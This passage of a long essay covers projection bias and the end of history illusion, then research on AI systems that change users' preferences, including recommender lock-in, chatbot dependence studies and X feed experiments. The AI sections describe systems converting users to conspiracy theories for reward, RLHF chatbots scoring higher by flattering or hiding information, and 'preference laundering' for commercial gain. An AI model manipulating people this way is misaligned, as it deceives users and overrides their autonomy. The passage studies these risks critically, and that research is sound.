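Projection bias can be especially harmful when today's choice changes tomorrow's tastes. Suppose the pleasure people get from spending depends on how far it exceeds what they are used to. Someone who is used to spending 20 and now spends 30 gets 10 units of pleasure. Once they are used to 30, spending 30 gives them none, but if α is 0.4, they predict 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. They therefore tend to spend too much early in life and leave too little for later. As they get used to spending more, they may also save less than they had planned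 and delay retirement to pay for their new habits.

Projection bias and present bias can both make people save less than they planned, but the two explanations differ when people get poorer. Someone whose spending is falling will lose some of their expensive tastes, but will underestimate how much their tastes will change. Projection bias therefore predicts that they will save more than they planned.

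People may underestimate both the harm an addictive drug will do and how much they will come to want it. The second error allows someone to start smoking while sincerely planning to stop. Loewenstein and colleagues cite American figures showing that, among high-school students who smoked less than one cigarette a day, only 15% thought they might be smoking in five years, but 42% were. Overconfidence about willpower could explain some of this gap.

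A study of heroin addicts by Giordano and colleagues is harder to explain that way. Addicts at a clinic that gave them a substitute drug chose between extra cash and an extra dose, either of which they would receive five days later. Those who chose just before that day's dose valued the extra one almost twice as much as those who chose just after it, though the timing should not have affected how much they would want the drug five days later. If addicts misjudge a craving they know so well, we should be cautious about applying Stigler and Becker's conclusion, which assumes that users correctly foresee heroin's effects.

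Durable goods cause a different problem. Suppose the tent will last for 20 days of use, and buying it means giving up other things worth 250 to you. Buying it is a mistake, because its true value is 20 × 10 = 200. But on the sunny Saturday you expect a value of 20 × 18 = 360, so you buy it. On a wet day, when camping is worth nothing to you, you would expect only 20 × 6 = 120 and would not buy it.

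If you have only one chance to buy a tent, projection bias can make you buy too readily or not readily enough. If you have repeated chances, it tends to make you buy too readily, because you can still buy after a gloomy day but may not be able to undo a purchase made on a keen one. In this example, you will buy the tent on the first day when camping is worth more than 16.25 to you.

When people expect their current mood to last, shops have a reason to create that mood and make buying quick. Gyms can sell a year's membership to someone who is enthusiastic today. DellaVigna and Malmendier found that members of three New England health clubs who paid a flat monthly fee spent about $17 per visit, although they could have paid $10 each time. They attributed this to overconfidence about self-control. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that fading enthusiasm may also contribute, but the price per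 visit doesn't show how much.

### Snacks, winter clothes and cars

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 employees in Amsterdam. Each person chose a snack to receive a week later, either late in the afternoon, when they would probably be hungry, or straight after lunch. They also made the choice at one of those two times. The snacks were fruit or less healthy things such as chocolate bars and crisps. These are the percentages who chose an unhealthy snack:

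| | Will be hungry when it arrives | Will have just had lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing while hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Choosing just after lunch | 56% | 26% |

People took their future hunger into account, since the values in both rows fall from left to right. But their present hunger also influenced them, although it would be gone long before the snack arrived. The errors were about the same size in both directions. Read and van Leeuwen used time of day as a proxy for hunger, so tiredness may also have played a part.

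When the snacks arrived, Read and van Leeuwen let everyone choose again. About 70 of the roughly 100 people who had asked for fruit switched to something unhealthy, while only about five people switched the other way. Not all of this looks like failed prediction, because people who were hungry both times switched too, and they could have predicted their later appetite from how hungry they were when they first chose. Read and van Leeuwen think these people wanted to impose some self-control on their later selves. On this reading, the switch comes from present bias, and only the difference between the rows of the table comes from projection bias.

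Clothing returns offer some of the clearest evidence from outside the laboratory. In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) studied orders for cold-weather items and estimated that customers are 3.95% more likely to return an item if the temperature on the day they order it is 30°F lower. The effect is small, but it shows customers changing their minds, which can't be seen from sales figures alone.

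In *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets* (2012), Busse and colleagues examined more than forty million vehicle transactions and four million house purchases, but had no data on returns. The weather at the time of purchase strongly affected whether people bought a convertible, a four-wheel drive or a black car, although most buyers will drive the car in all kinds of weather. Swimming pools and central air conditioning also added more to the value of a house in summer.

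Some of these buyers may have judged their future tastes correctly, since a heatwave can remind people of a discomfort they will face every summer. Bonan, Cattaneo and colleagues (2024), in *Daily temperature and sales of energy-using durables*, found that an online retailer sold more air conditioners on hot days and fewer dryers on hot, windy ones. The weather did not affect sales of appliances that are equally useful in any weather. On hotter days, air conditioner shoppers also searched less, and the extra purchases were of less efficient models. Bonan and colleagues think memory and attention can explain this pattern. If so, some customers may have been right to want an air conditioner but careless in choosing the model.

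Experience doesn't seem to eliminate projection bias, since office workers still show it after being hungry thousands of times. In another mug experiment by Van Boven and colleagues, buyers learned over five rounds to offer owners more. When the experimenters replaced the mug with a different object of similar value, the buyers went back to offering too little, because they had learned only the mug's price and not that owners get attached to things.

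### The end of history illusion

The preference changes that create problems for theories of prudence can take decades, whereas hunger and bad weather soon pass. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, studied such slow changes in more than 19,000 people, most of them aged 18 to 68. Some people reported how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. The researchers compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the reports of 40-year-olds, so that both concerned the same decade of life.

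Quoidbach and colleagues found that people consistently expected to change less over the next decade than people ten years older reported having changed over the past one. This was true of personality, values such as success and security, and simple preferences such as favourite food. They named this the end of history illusion, because people seem to think they have only recently become the person they will remain.

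Jarrett (2013), in *"The End of History Illusion" Illusion*, objected that the comparison relies on people's memories of themselves, and that the 40-year-olds may have exaggerated how much they had changed. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to deal with this by asking about things that are easy to remember, such as a best friend's name. They also looked at 3,808 Americans who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. On a measure where 1 means no change, the two sets of results scored 0.52. In the new survey, remembered change scored 0.51 and predicted change scored 0.65, so people seem to have remembered about the right amount of change and predicted too little. However, the two groups took different tests. People's answers also vary slightly from day to day, which makes the change between two sittings look larger than it was.

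Another difficulty is that predicting no change may simply be a person's best guess. Suppose you think your best friend and your favourite food, hobby, type of music and type of holiday each have a 40% chance of being different in ten years. Each is more likely to stay the same than to change, so you predict no changes, even though you expect about two in total. If two do change, you will appear to have been under an illusion, although your expectations were right.

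Quoidbach and colleagues partly answered this worry by asking another 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person". They found the same gap, although the answers again depended on memory.

People change less as they get older, so expecting less change than one remembers can also be accurate. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years but expected to stay the same over the next ten. That roughly matches how these traits usually develop. This slowing with age doesn't account for the main 2013 result, because that study compared predictions and memories of the same decade of life.

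Urminsky and co-authors compared people's predictions with how much they actually changed, which is closer to the test Jarrett wanted. On average, people underestimated change both when predicting it and when recalling it. If people remember less change than occurred, comparing predictions with remembered change makes the illusion look smaller than it is. People were especially likely to overlook changes for the worse.

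*Personality traits are less stable than people think* (2026) reports that many people still regard personality as largely fixed. According to the news site Silicon Canals, an analysis of four countries found that people underestimated change in all five main personality traits. But they had a fair idea of which characteristics change more than others. The correlation between perceived and measured net change was 0.59.

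People probably underestimate slow changes in themselves, but most of the later evidence concerns personality, and the same figures may not hold for preferences. *HorizonBench* (2026), a project that surveys people's preferences repeatedly, cites earlier research in which personality was only weakly associated with economic preferences, such as willingness to take risks.

The 2013 paper includes one direct test of whether the illusion might lead people to overpay. Some participants said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. Others said they would pay only $80 for a concert in the coming week by the band that was their favourite ten years ago. There were only 170 participants, and nobody bought a ticket. Some of the difference may also be due to bands getting worse rather than listeners' tastes changing.

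### When a forecast is a mistake

Someone who buys the tent expecting 18 a day and gets 10 has made a mistake by their own standard, because they wanted to know how much they would enjoy camping. We can say this without deciding whether earlier or later preferences should take priority.

Projection bias can also distort a choice between lives. In the earlier parenthood example, a person rates a childless life at 8 and parenthood at 4, but would rate parenthood at 10 after becoming a parent. If their present self gets a quarter of the weight and their later self gets the rest, parenthood scores 8.5, so they should have children. But with α at 0.4, they predict a later rating of only 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6. Parenthood then appears to score 6.7, so they stay childless.

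This person has counted their present self twice, first in the weights and then in the forecast. This has the same effect as giving their present self 55% of the weight. Correcting the forecast would restore the weights they meant to use, but they still wouldn't know whether a quarter was the right weight.

### Cooling-off periods

Mistaken forecasts are a good reason for cooling-off laws, which in the United States let consumers cancel certain purchases within a few days. Someone who buys a tent in sunny weather can reconsider when the weather is duller. Loewenstein and colleagues add that sellers have less reason to stir up enthusiasm if customers can return the goods once it fades. Many American states similarly require a delay between filing for marriage or divorce and the marriage or divorce taking effect.

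A delay before a purchase may protect people better than a right to return things afterwards. Experiments with mugs show that people don't expect to get attached to what they own. A buyer might take a tent home because he can return it, and then find he doesn't want to give it up.

Waiting to decide helps only if the feeling passes in time, and a calmer state isn't always better for making decisions. The employees who had just eaten lunch underestimated how much they would want chocolate when hungry, so letting them calm down would not have improved their forecasts. Waiting a few days will also do little to help people predict slow changes, such as whether they would come to love being a parent.

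### Separating mistakes from changes of values

Loewenstein and colleagues mention a study in which 10% of healthy people said they would accept a grueling course of chemotherapy for three more months of life, compared with 42% of cancer patients. They suggest that healthy people fail to foresee how much they would value each day when they had few left. But the percentages would also fit if some healthy people correctly expect that they would want the treatment, and still don't want to die that way.

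To tell them apart, researchers need three answers from the same person: what they now want for the later time, what they expect to want then, and what they do want when the time comes. For someone who refuses the treatment while healthy and wants it when ill, the answers would look like this:

| | Wants now, for the later time | Expects to want later | Wants later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken forecast | No treatment | No treatment | Treatment |
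| Foreseen change of values | No treatment | Treatment | Treatment |

Read and van Leeuwen recorded people's earlier and later preferences but not their forecasts, so they had to infer what people expected from how hungry they were. *HorizonBench* offers a more direct test. Its participants rate 52 preferences, from food to risk, and forecast their ratings for every later survey. If they have projection bias, their forecasts should change less than their actual ratings do. Flat forecasts could also be the best guesses of people who expect to change but don't know in which direction, so it would help to ask participants how likely they think various changes are.

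Researchers could then correct people's forecasts and ask again what they want for the later time. Someone who refused chemotherapy only because they expected to go on refusing it might leave the decision to their later self. Someone who still refuses has a conflict of values that better information won't settle. Nagel's young man might be in this position if he wrongly expects to love risk for ever, but dislikes the thought of a cautious old age just as much after learning that he will probably enjoy it.

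## Which preferences an AI system should serve when it can change them

An AI assistant might one day predict people's future tastes better than they can, but an assistant that talks to someone every day may also change what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. This is a familiar conflict between an earlier and a later self. But suppose the developers had trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. In training, it might have learned that soothing her worries about health works better than urging her to eat well. Alice would then eat badly and feel sincerely satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified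 her at the start.

### Making preferences part of what the system changes

Engineers often model a series of decisions as a Markov decision process. The model has a set of states the world can be in (s), a set of actions (a), the probability T(s′ | s, a) that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) that scores each step. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total score over a number of steps, H, called the horizon.

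If the scores represent a person's preferences, those preferences never change in this model. Carroll and colleagues therefore add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how they evaluate events, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can now change the person as well as the world, so the probabilities become T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a). Each cognitive state also has its own reward function, Rθ(s, a, s′), so two selves can score the same step differently, as in the rows of the attitude grid. The model has no rule for choosing whose score to use.

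In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. If it later stops, he goes back to how he was. His two possible selves score each step like this:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Judged by Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment, as judged by Bob at that moment. The first exposure scores −100, because he still hates the idea, but every later one scores 100:

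| Horizon | Total if it never shows them | Total if it always does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

Converting Bob scores 110 less than leaving him alone at the first step and 90 more at each later step, so a system with a horizon of more than two steps will convert him. Bricker's average gives the same totals as this table, and the converted life also scores higher under the diagonal rule, at 100 a step against 10. Bykvist could object that Bob's new attitudes aren't autonomous, but the numbers don't show whether they are.

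Carroll and colleagues illustrate this point with a second example. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want, but once she is energised she will be glad of the nudges and want more. Her scores are the same as Bob's, so any rule based only on the scores must either convert Bob and nudge Diana or leave them both alone. Many people would want the system to help Diana and leave Bob alone, though some would think Diana has a right to stay on the couch.

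### Eight possible objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that developers might give a system. In this table, r(θ, t) is the score that the person in cognitive state θ gives to step t, and sums run over all the steps up to the horizon:

| Objective | What the system maximises | Similar view of wellbeing or prudence |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ r(θₜ, t), using the self who exists at each step | Bykvist's diagonal rule, added up over time |
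| Final | Σ r(θ at the end, t) | Approval in hindsight |
| Initial | Σ r(θ₀, t), using the self who exists at the start | Sidgwick's formula |
| Natural shifts | Σ r(θ, t), weighting each θ by its probability at step t if the system did nothing | Dorsey's ban on preferences that the choice creates |
| Constrained real-time | The real-time total, using only policies that leave the person's preferences to develop as they would have anyway | None, since it avoids choices that change which selves exist |
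| Myopic | r(θₜ, t) for the present step alone | Letting each self decide for its own moment |
| Privileged | Σ r(θ*, t), for one chosen θ* | Harsanyi's informed preferences, or some other ideal |
| Pareto with unambiguous desirability | Any policy that every possible self finds at least as good as inaction, and that no other such policy improves on for one self without making it worse for another | The multi-self Pareto criterion |

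They then work out what a system would do in several small examples. Besides Bob and Diana, there is Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would dislike the life if he took it up. There is also a user who enjoys clickbait at first but then becomes disillusioned with everything the system recommends. With a horizon of at least three steps, the results are:

| Objective | Converts Bob? | Makes Derek a poet? | Shows clickbait? | Nudges Diana? |
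|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Yes | No | Only at the last step | Yes |
| Final | Yes | Yes, until the last step | No | Yes |
| Initial | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Natural shifts | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Constrained real-time | No | No | No | No |
| Myopic | No | Yes | Yes, at first | No |
| Pareto | No | No | No | No |

The privileged objective is missing because its results depend on which self the developers choose. If they choose the ambitious Derek, for example, the system will make him a poet and so replace the self it was meant to serve.

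### Systems that create satisfied users

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that plan ahead already pursue something close to the real-time objective. Developers usually treat a click as the reward, and users click according to their preferences at the time, so these systems can also get clicks by changing what users prefer.

The real-time objective can override a preference that all of a person's selves share. Suppose someone's present self scores inaction at 5 and some influence at 0, while the self that the influence would produce scores inaction at 25 and the influence at 20. Both selves prefer inaction, but the system will exert the influence because it can then get scores of 20 or more instead of 5. Carroll and colleagues count this against the objective. The example has the same structure as the grid that led Bykvist to give up Dominance, so Bykvist would presumably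 accept the result. However, someone might accept the result for their own life and still not want a company's software to act on it.

The final objective gives the system even more freedom. The system converts Bob even with a horizon of a single step, because his earlier self's −100 never enters the sum. It keeps Derek writing until the last step and then stops. His old ambition returns, and he looks back with approval on years he disliked at the time.

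Something like this objective may already influence chatbots. Developers commonly train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare finished answers and the system learns to produce the kind they choose. Because people judge an answer only after reading it, the system can improve its score by flattering them or hiding information. Harman's objection to "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning is stronger here, because a person who expects to be glad of a choice doesn't usually make it because it will make them easy to please.

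### Why the initial preferences are not a safe choice

A system that maximises only the preferences people started with can still have a reason to change their later ones. This approach works for Bob as he is now. But if he already believes in conspiracies when the developers record his preferences, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he loses interest, it will revive his interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Updating the record from time to time may not help, because someone the system has kept in one state will keep asking for the same things.

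Lock-in can do harm even where nobody has extreme views. Charlie uses a therapy chatbot that learned what he wanted when he still approved of some unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot may encourage habits that he would otherwise have come to question. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a robot that helps someone play a cooking game. The player likes delivering plates, but would grow to like handling onions if they tried it. A robot that maximises the player's initial preferences has an incentive to keep them from handling onions.

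Derek's case shows the opposite fault, because serving his initial preferences changes them. The system encourages him to write, since that is what he most wants. Once he is a poet, he scores each step at −10, but the system keeps encouraging him because it still uses his old scores. Sidgwick's formula has the same problem in the marriage case.

### Short and long horizons

Shortening a system's planning horizon prevents some influence on people's preferences, but not all of it. It helps with Bob, since converting him isn't worthwhile within two steps, and it rules out influence that takes many steps to carry out. But clickbait works immediately. A system with a horizon of one step will use it because the system's objective leaves out the user's later disappointment.

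A longer horizon includes that disappointment in the sum, and Carroll and colleagues say this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But it also allows slower kinds of influence, such as getting people addicted. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for the real-time objective when a person has two possible reward functions and can't return to the first after changing to the second. If the person's average score after the change would be higher than the best average without it, a system with a long enough horizon will always cause the change. The initial loss doesn't matter in the long run, because it happens once and the gains continue indefinitely.

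It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. A recommender might choose one video at a time, picking whichever it predicts will lead to the most viewing in that session. If its developers keep retraining it on the results and its predictions are accurate enough, it will eventually choose the same sequences as a system that plans the whole session. Real predictions are less accurate and audiences change, so nobody knows how closely this describes actual recommenders.

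### How strong is the conclusion?

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. They suggest there may be no straightforward solution, but remain fairly hopeful because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

The failure of eight objectives doesn't prove that a ninth would fail. The comparison between Bob and Diana is more general, since it applies to any rule that uses only the scores and the way they change. But it depends on leaving out facts that most of us would use to tell the two cases apart, such as that Bob's new preferences probably rest on false beliefs and Diana's don't. The model can leave this difference out because its cognitive states include beliefs, and because current methods of learning what people want don't separate beliefs from preferences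 very well. Carroll and colleagues agree that it seems strange to call a change of belief a change of reward function. If a system could separate the two, it could leave Bob alone for the same reason that Pettigrew ignores the boy's mistaken idea of police work. Derek would still be a problem, since he may know exactly what a poet's life is like.

The real-time result also depends on scoring Bob's preferences before and after conversion on a common scale. If we divide both of converted Bob's scores by ten, his preferences stay the same, but each later exposure is worth only 10, the same as leaving him alone. The system never makes up for the loss at the first step, so it doesn't convert him at any horizon. Carroll and colleagues add that Bob could protect himself by exaggerating how much he would hate conversion, but the converted Bob could exaggerate too.

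### What counts as doing nothing

Three of the objectives and the paper's definition of influence depend on what would happen if the system did nothing. Carroll and colleagues say a policy influences someone if that person's preferences develop differently than they would under inaction. This definition is easy to apply to a personal trainer that can stay silent, but much harder to apply to a news feed, which has to put something at the top. Researchers have compared feeds to reverse chronological order, random recommendations and no platform at all. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

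All three objectives protected Bob only because we had labelled the harmless option "doing nothing". The status quo had the same advantage in the case of the two workers and their savings scheme. Suppose instead that Bob's feed shows conspiracy theories by default, so that showing them counts as inaction, and that all the scores stay the same. Under the Pareto objective, the system must keep showing them, because the converted Bob would object if it stopped. Under the constrained objective, Bob's preferences must develop as they would have by default, so the system has to convert him. The natural-shifts objective uses the converted Bob's scores from the second step onwards, so it soon gives the same result.

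The Pareto objective has a further problem, which gets worse as systems get more persuasive. It gives a veto to every self the person could become under any policy, including selves that only a very bad policy would produce. Bricker refused to give such selves a vote. Suppose Alice would like an occasional reminder to take a walk, and would go on liking it. If the assistant could also turn her into someone who hates walking, that possible Alice can veto the reminder.

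The objective can sometimes guide the system. For example, suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and all of Taylor's possible selves agree that remaining undecided is the worst outcome. The system may then encourage either career, but the objective doesn't determine which.

The paper's charge of excessive caution is less secure than the other half of its conclusion, because it depends on the baseline, meaning what we count as inaction. With a different baseline, the same rules would require the system to change people. The other half holds whichever baseline we choose. Bob still becomes a conspiracy theorist under the real-time objective, and Derek is still stuck with his poems under the initial one.

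### Limits on influence instead of a better objective

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, respond that influence on preferences is unavoidable and often welcome, so developers should limit it instead of trying to eliminate it. They propose that a system should maximise its best estimate of a person's wellbeing within five constraints:

- It shouldn't create too much conflict between the person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values.
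- The person should still endorse the result at the end.
- The person's preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast from where a baseline would have taken them.
- The system shouldn't make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

These constraints handle the examples better than any of the eight objectives. The fourth constraint protects Bob if the theories are false, and the second protects Derek, who wouldn't endorse his life as a poet. Diana's trainer could satisfy all five if the limit on influence is loose enough to allow a change of mood.

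The third constraint replaces the ban in the constrained real-time objective with two limits. At each step, the system compares the person's expected preferences with those they would have under the baseline. The difference must stay below one limit at every step and below another in total. If both limits were zero, the constraint would be almost the same as the original ban. Kanwal and Tran also let the baseline vary. For an educational system, it might be a human tutor instead of no intervention. They accept that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when addiction or discrimination is already influencing how someone's preferences develop.

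Kanwal and Tran do not specify the limits, the measure of distance or the baseline. To estimate the person's true wellbeing over time, including how far they get what they prefer, their system must also already know which of the person's changing preferences count. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, describes a related proposal by Klassen and colleagues to judge satisfaction over a whole course of events instead of single outputs. This does not settle which preferences count, since Carroll and colleagues' objectives all score whole courses of events and still give conflicting results.

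### Lock-in without any plan to cause it

A system may hold people's values back simply because its picture of them is out of date. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model this with two equations:

change in the user's values = α × (assistant's record − user's values) + w × (values that suit the times − user's values)

change in the assistant's record = λ × (user's values − assistant's record)

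Here α is how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its record of them, w is how quickly the user learns from the world, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its record. If the values that suit the times move at a steady speed, the user's values eventually lag them by (α + λ) ÷ (λ × w) steps. With the paper's default settings of 0.1 for α and λ and 0.05 for w, the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 without any pull from the assistant. Raising λ to 0.5 reduces it to 24, so most of the lag the assistant adds comes from slow updating.

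The distance between the user and the assistant's record doesn't depend on α. However strongly the assistant holds users back, it seems to understand them equally well, so they have no reason to stop using it. In a simulation of a sudden change in conditions, users whose assistants pulled on them weakly soon adapted, while those whose assistants pulled strongly stayed badly adapted and kept using the assistants.

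Tomašev and colleagues conclude that no fixed strength of influence avoids this cost. That follows from their equations, but these assume that some set of values suits the times and that people do better by adopting it. If the times favoured conspiracy theories, an assistant that kept Bob from adopting them would be helping him. The model therefore explains how lock-in could happen, but judging whether it would be bad for the person requires a standard other than their own preferences.

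### Commercial motives and later regret

This assumes that developers want to serve the user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts people's wishes in a commercially or politically useful direction and then appears to serve them. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) categorizes this kind of influence separately from steering a single purchase because it works across many conversations. For instance, an assistant might keep recommending the same tools or store associations with a brand in its memory. Dixit and Norman could judge an advertising campaign by people's tastes before and after it, but that is much harder when each user gets a different campaign and nobody knows when it began.

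Detecting such influence requires a way to tell it from an ordinary change of mind. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) offers working criteria for conversations with chatbots. A change counts as distortion only if there is explicit evidence that the chatbot caused it, such as a user saying that the chatbot talked them into a view that isn't really theirs. A new view that fits the user's deeper commitments is a sign of legitimate development. The criteria are sensible for avoiding false alarms, but they rely on people coming to regret the change. Bob would have no regrets after his conversion, and neither would Alice, so the criteria would miss the cases in which the influence had worked completely.

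## Evidence that algorithms and chatbots change what users want

Bob and Alice are fictional, so their cases don't show whether the systems people already use change their preferences. Changes in behaviour are easy to find but harder to interpret. Suppose Nina joins a social network and two months later is reading far more about crime. Perhaps the feed shows her more crime stories, or reading them has become a habit. She may have come to believe that crime is rising, without necessarily wanting safety more than before. A fourth possibility, and the only one that involves a change in her basic preferences, is that she now cares more about safety relative to privacy, whatever the facts are.

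Researchers could separate these possibilities by assigning people to different feeds at random and then checking when the difference between the groups disappears:

| What the feed changed | When the difference between groups should shrink |
|---|---|
| Exposure | When everyone chooses from the same stories |
| Habits | When everyone takes a break from the feed |
| Beliefs | When everyone gets the same accurate information |
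| Basic preferences | In none of these cases |

The tests aren't perfect, since a new preference can also fade during a break. But they show how much researchers have to measure before concluding that a system changed what people want.

### Turning a feed algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X could choose between a feed selected by the platform's algorithm and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid American users to spend about seven weeks on one or the other, assigned at random. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Here is how those who had to turn the algorithm on compared with those who stayed as they were:

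| | Stayed on the chronological feed | Turned the algorithm on |
|---|---|---|
| Shared Republican policy priorities, such as immigration and crime | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Followed at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

Turning the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. That is enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Among the much larger group who had been using the algorithm, turning it off had no detectable effect on these attitudes. Neither switch affected which party people identified with, their hostility to the other party or their wellbeing.

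Gauthier and colleagues think the effect lasted because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then kept appearing in their chronological feeds. After the experiment, people who had turned the algorithm on had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had left it off. However, people who originally chose the algorithmic feed may also have differed in personality from those who chose the chronological one, which could explain part of the asymmetry.

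Of the outcomes measured, the ranking of policy priorities is the closest to a preference. But someone who has read more about crime may rank it higher because they think there is more of it, and the experiment didn't test whether correcting people's beliefs would change their rankings. Views on Trump and the investigations also depend heavily on what people think happened. So the experiment is good evidence that an algorithm can have a lasting effect on political attitudes, but it doesn't show whether basic preferences changed.

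In experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one reduced people's use of the platforms but did not detectably change their political attitudes. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes two further experiments, one that showed people less from like-minded sources and one that showed them fewer reshared posts. Neither reduced polarised opinions. The X results could explain why the chronological feed had no detectable effect on attitudes, since these users had already had years to follow accounts that the algorithm recommended. That explanation works less well for the experiment that directly reduced content from like-minded sources, so its null result is better evidence that the effects on opinions are small.

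Other experiments have changed attitudes by moving particular kinds of content up or down in people's feeds. In one, independent researchers did this with posts expressing partisan animosity on X. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) notes that this affected feelings towards the other party more than the Meta experiments did, perhaps because it targeted the relevant content more precisely. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) also found that re-ranking feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit could reduce polarisation.

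The experiment in *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) encouraged young Americans to follow particular video creators and paid some of them for correct answers to quizzes about the creators. Among those with the quiz incentive, participants encouraged to follow progressive-minded creators moved left in their policy attitudes. This supports the idea that the accounts people follow matter a great deal. But the participants' understanding of how society works also changed, so at least part of the effect was probably on their beliefs.

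### Paying people to stay away

Experiments that pay people to leave a platform can measure preferences more directly, because researchers can ask how much money people would need to stay away. In 2018, the economist Hunt Allcott and three co-authors paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the US midterm elections. Afterwards, these users spent less time on Facebook than a control group and would accept less money to give it up again.

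The fall in price fits three explanations. Using Facebook may create some of the desire to use it. Or these people may have learned that life without Facebook was better than they had expected, and so corrected a forecast, like a buyer who finds that camping is less fun than it seemed on a sunny Saturday. Stigler and Becker could add that four weeks away had let people's Facebook skills and contacts decline, while their underlying tastes stayed the same. It would help to know what price people had expected to ask for after the break.

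In a later experiment, Allcott et al. (2025) measured mood before the 2020 election. People who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, compared with people who left for only the first week. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041 standard deviations, but according to Reason (2025), this result is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. These effects are small, and people can feel a little better without a platform while still wanting it as much as before.

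In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with 625 American ChatGPT users. A browser extension blocked AI assistants for one day or fourteen days. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations and led people to see others more often, although most of them had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Some asked family or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. The longer break had no significant effect on their emotional state.

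People who had taken the longer break from AI said two weeks after it ended that they were using AI less than the control group. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' use did not differ significantly. Perhaps people's view of their own habits had changed more than the habits had. To join the study, everyone had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, but Zhao and colleagues don't report asking how much they would want to be paid to give it up after the study. The result suggests that everyday use of AI displaces human company, but it doesn't show whether people came to want AI less.

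### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

The clearest evidence that a chatbot can create a desire for itself comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adjusted a language model's internal workings to produce five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was warm and acted eager for a relationship. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults one version to talk with for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people talked to a version only once.

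At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the month, people became sadder about their conversations ending, especially with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of this increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. They also felt less well understood over time. Relationship-seeking AI increased people's intentions to seek AI companionship, but four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

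Kirk and colleagues assigned the versions at random, so we can attribute the differences to the chatbots rather than to the kind of person who likes them. An intention to seek AI companionship is close to a preference, but it may rest partly on new beliefs, since people's views about whether AI is conscious also changed during the month.

This result makes the attitude grid harder to fill in. If a person enjoys a chatbot less each week but is more inclined to seek one out, two parts of what Bykvist calls favouring have moved in opposite directions, and it isn't obvious what number to enter. Developers face a similar problem, because ratings from a first conversation would overstate how much people like a friendly chatbot in the long run, while continued use might hide the decline.

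Other studies of chatbot users are harder to interpret. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) reports that in a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, heavier users ended up lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. But participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may use chatbots more. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) adds that people who trusted the chatbot more at the start became more dependent. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship with AI to lower wellbeing, but its participants also chose how much to use it.

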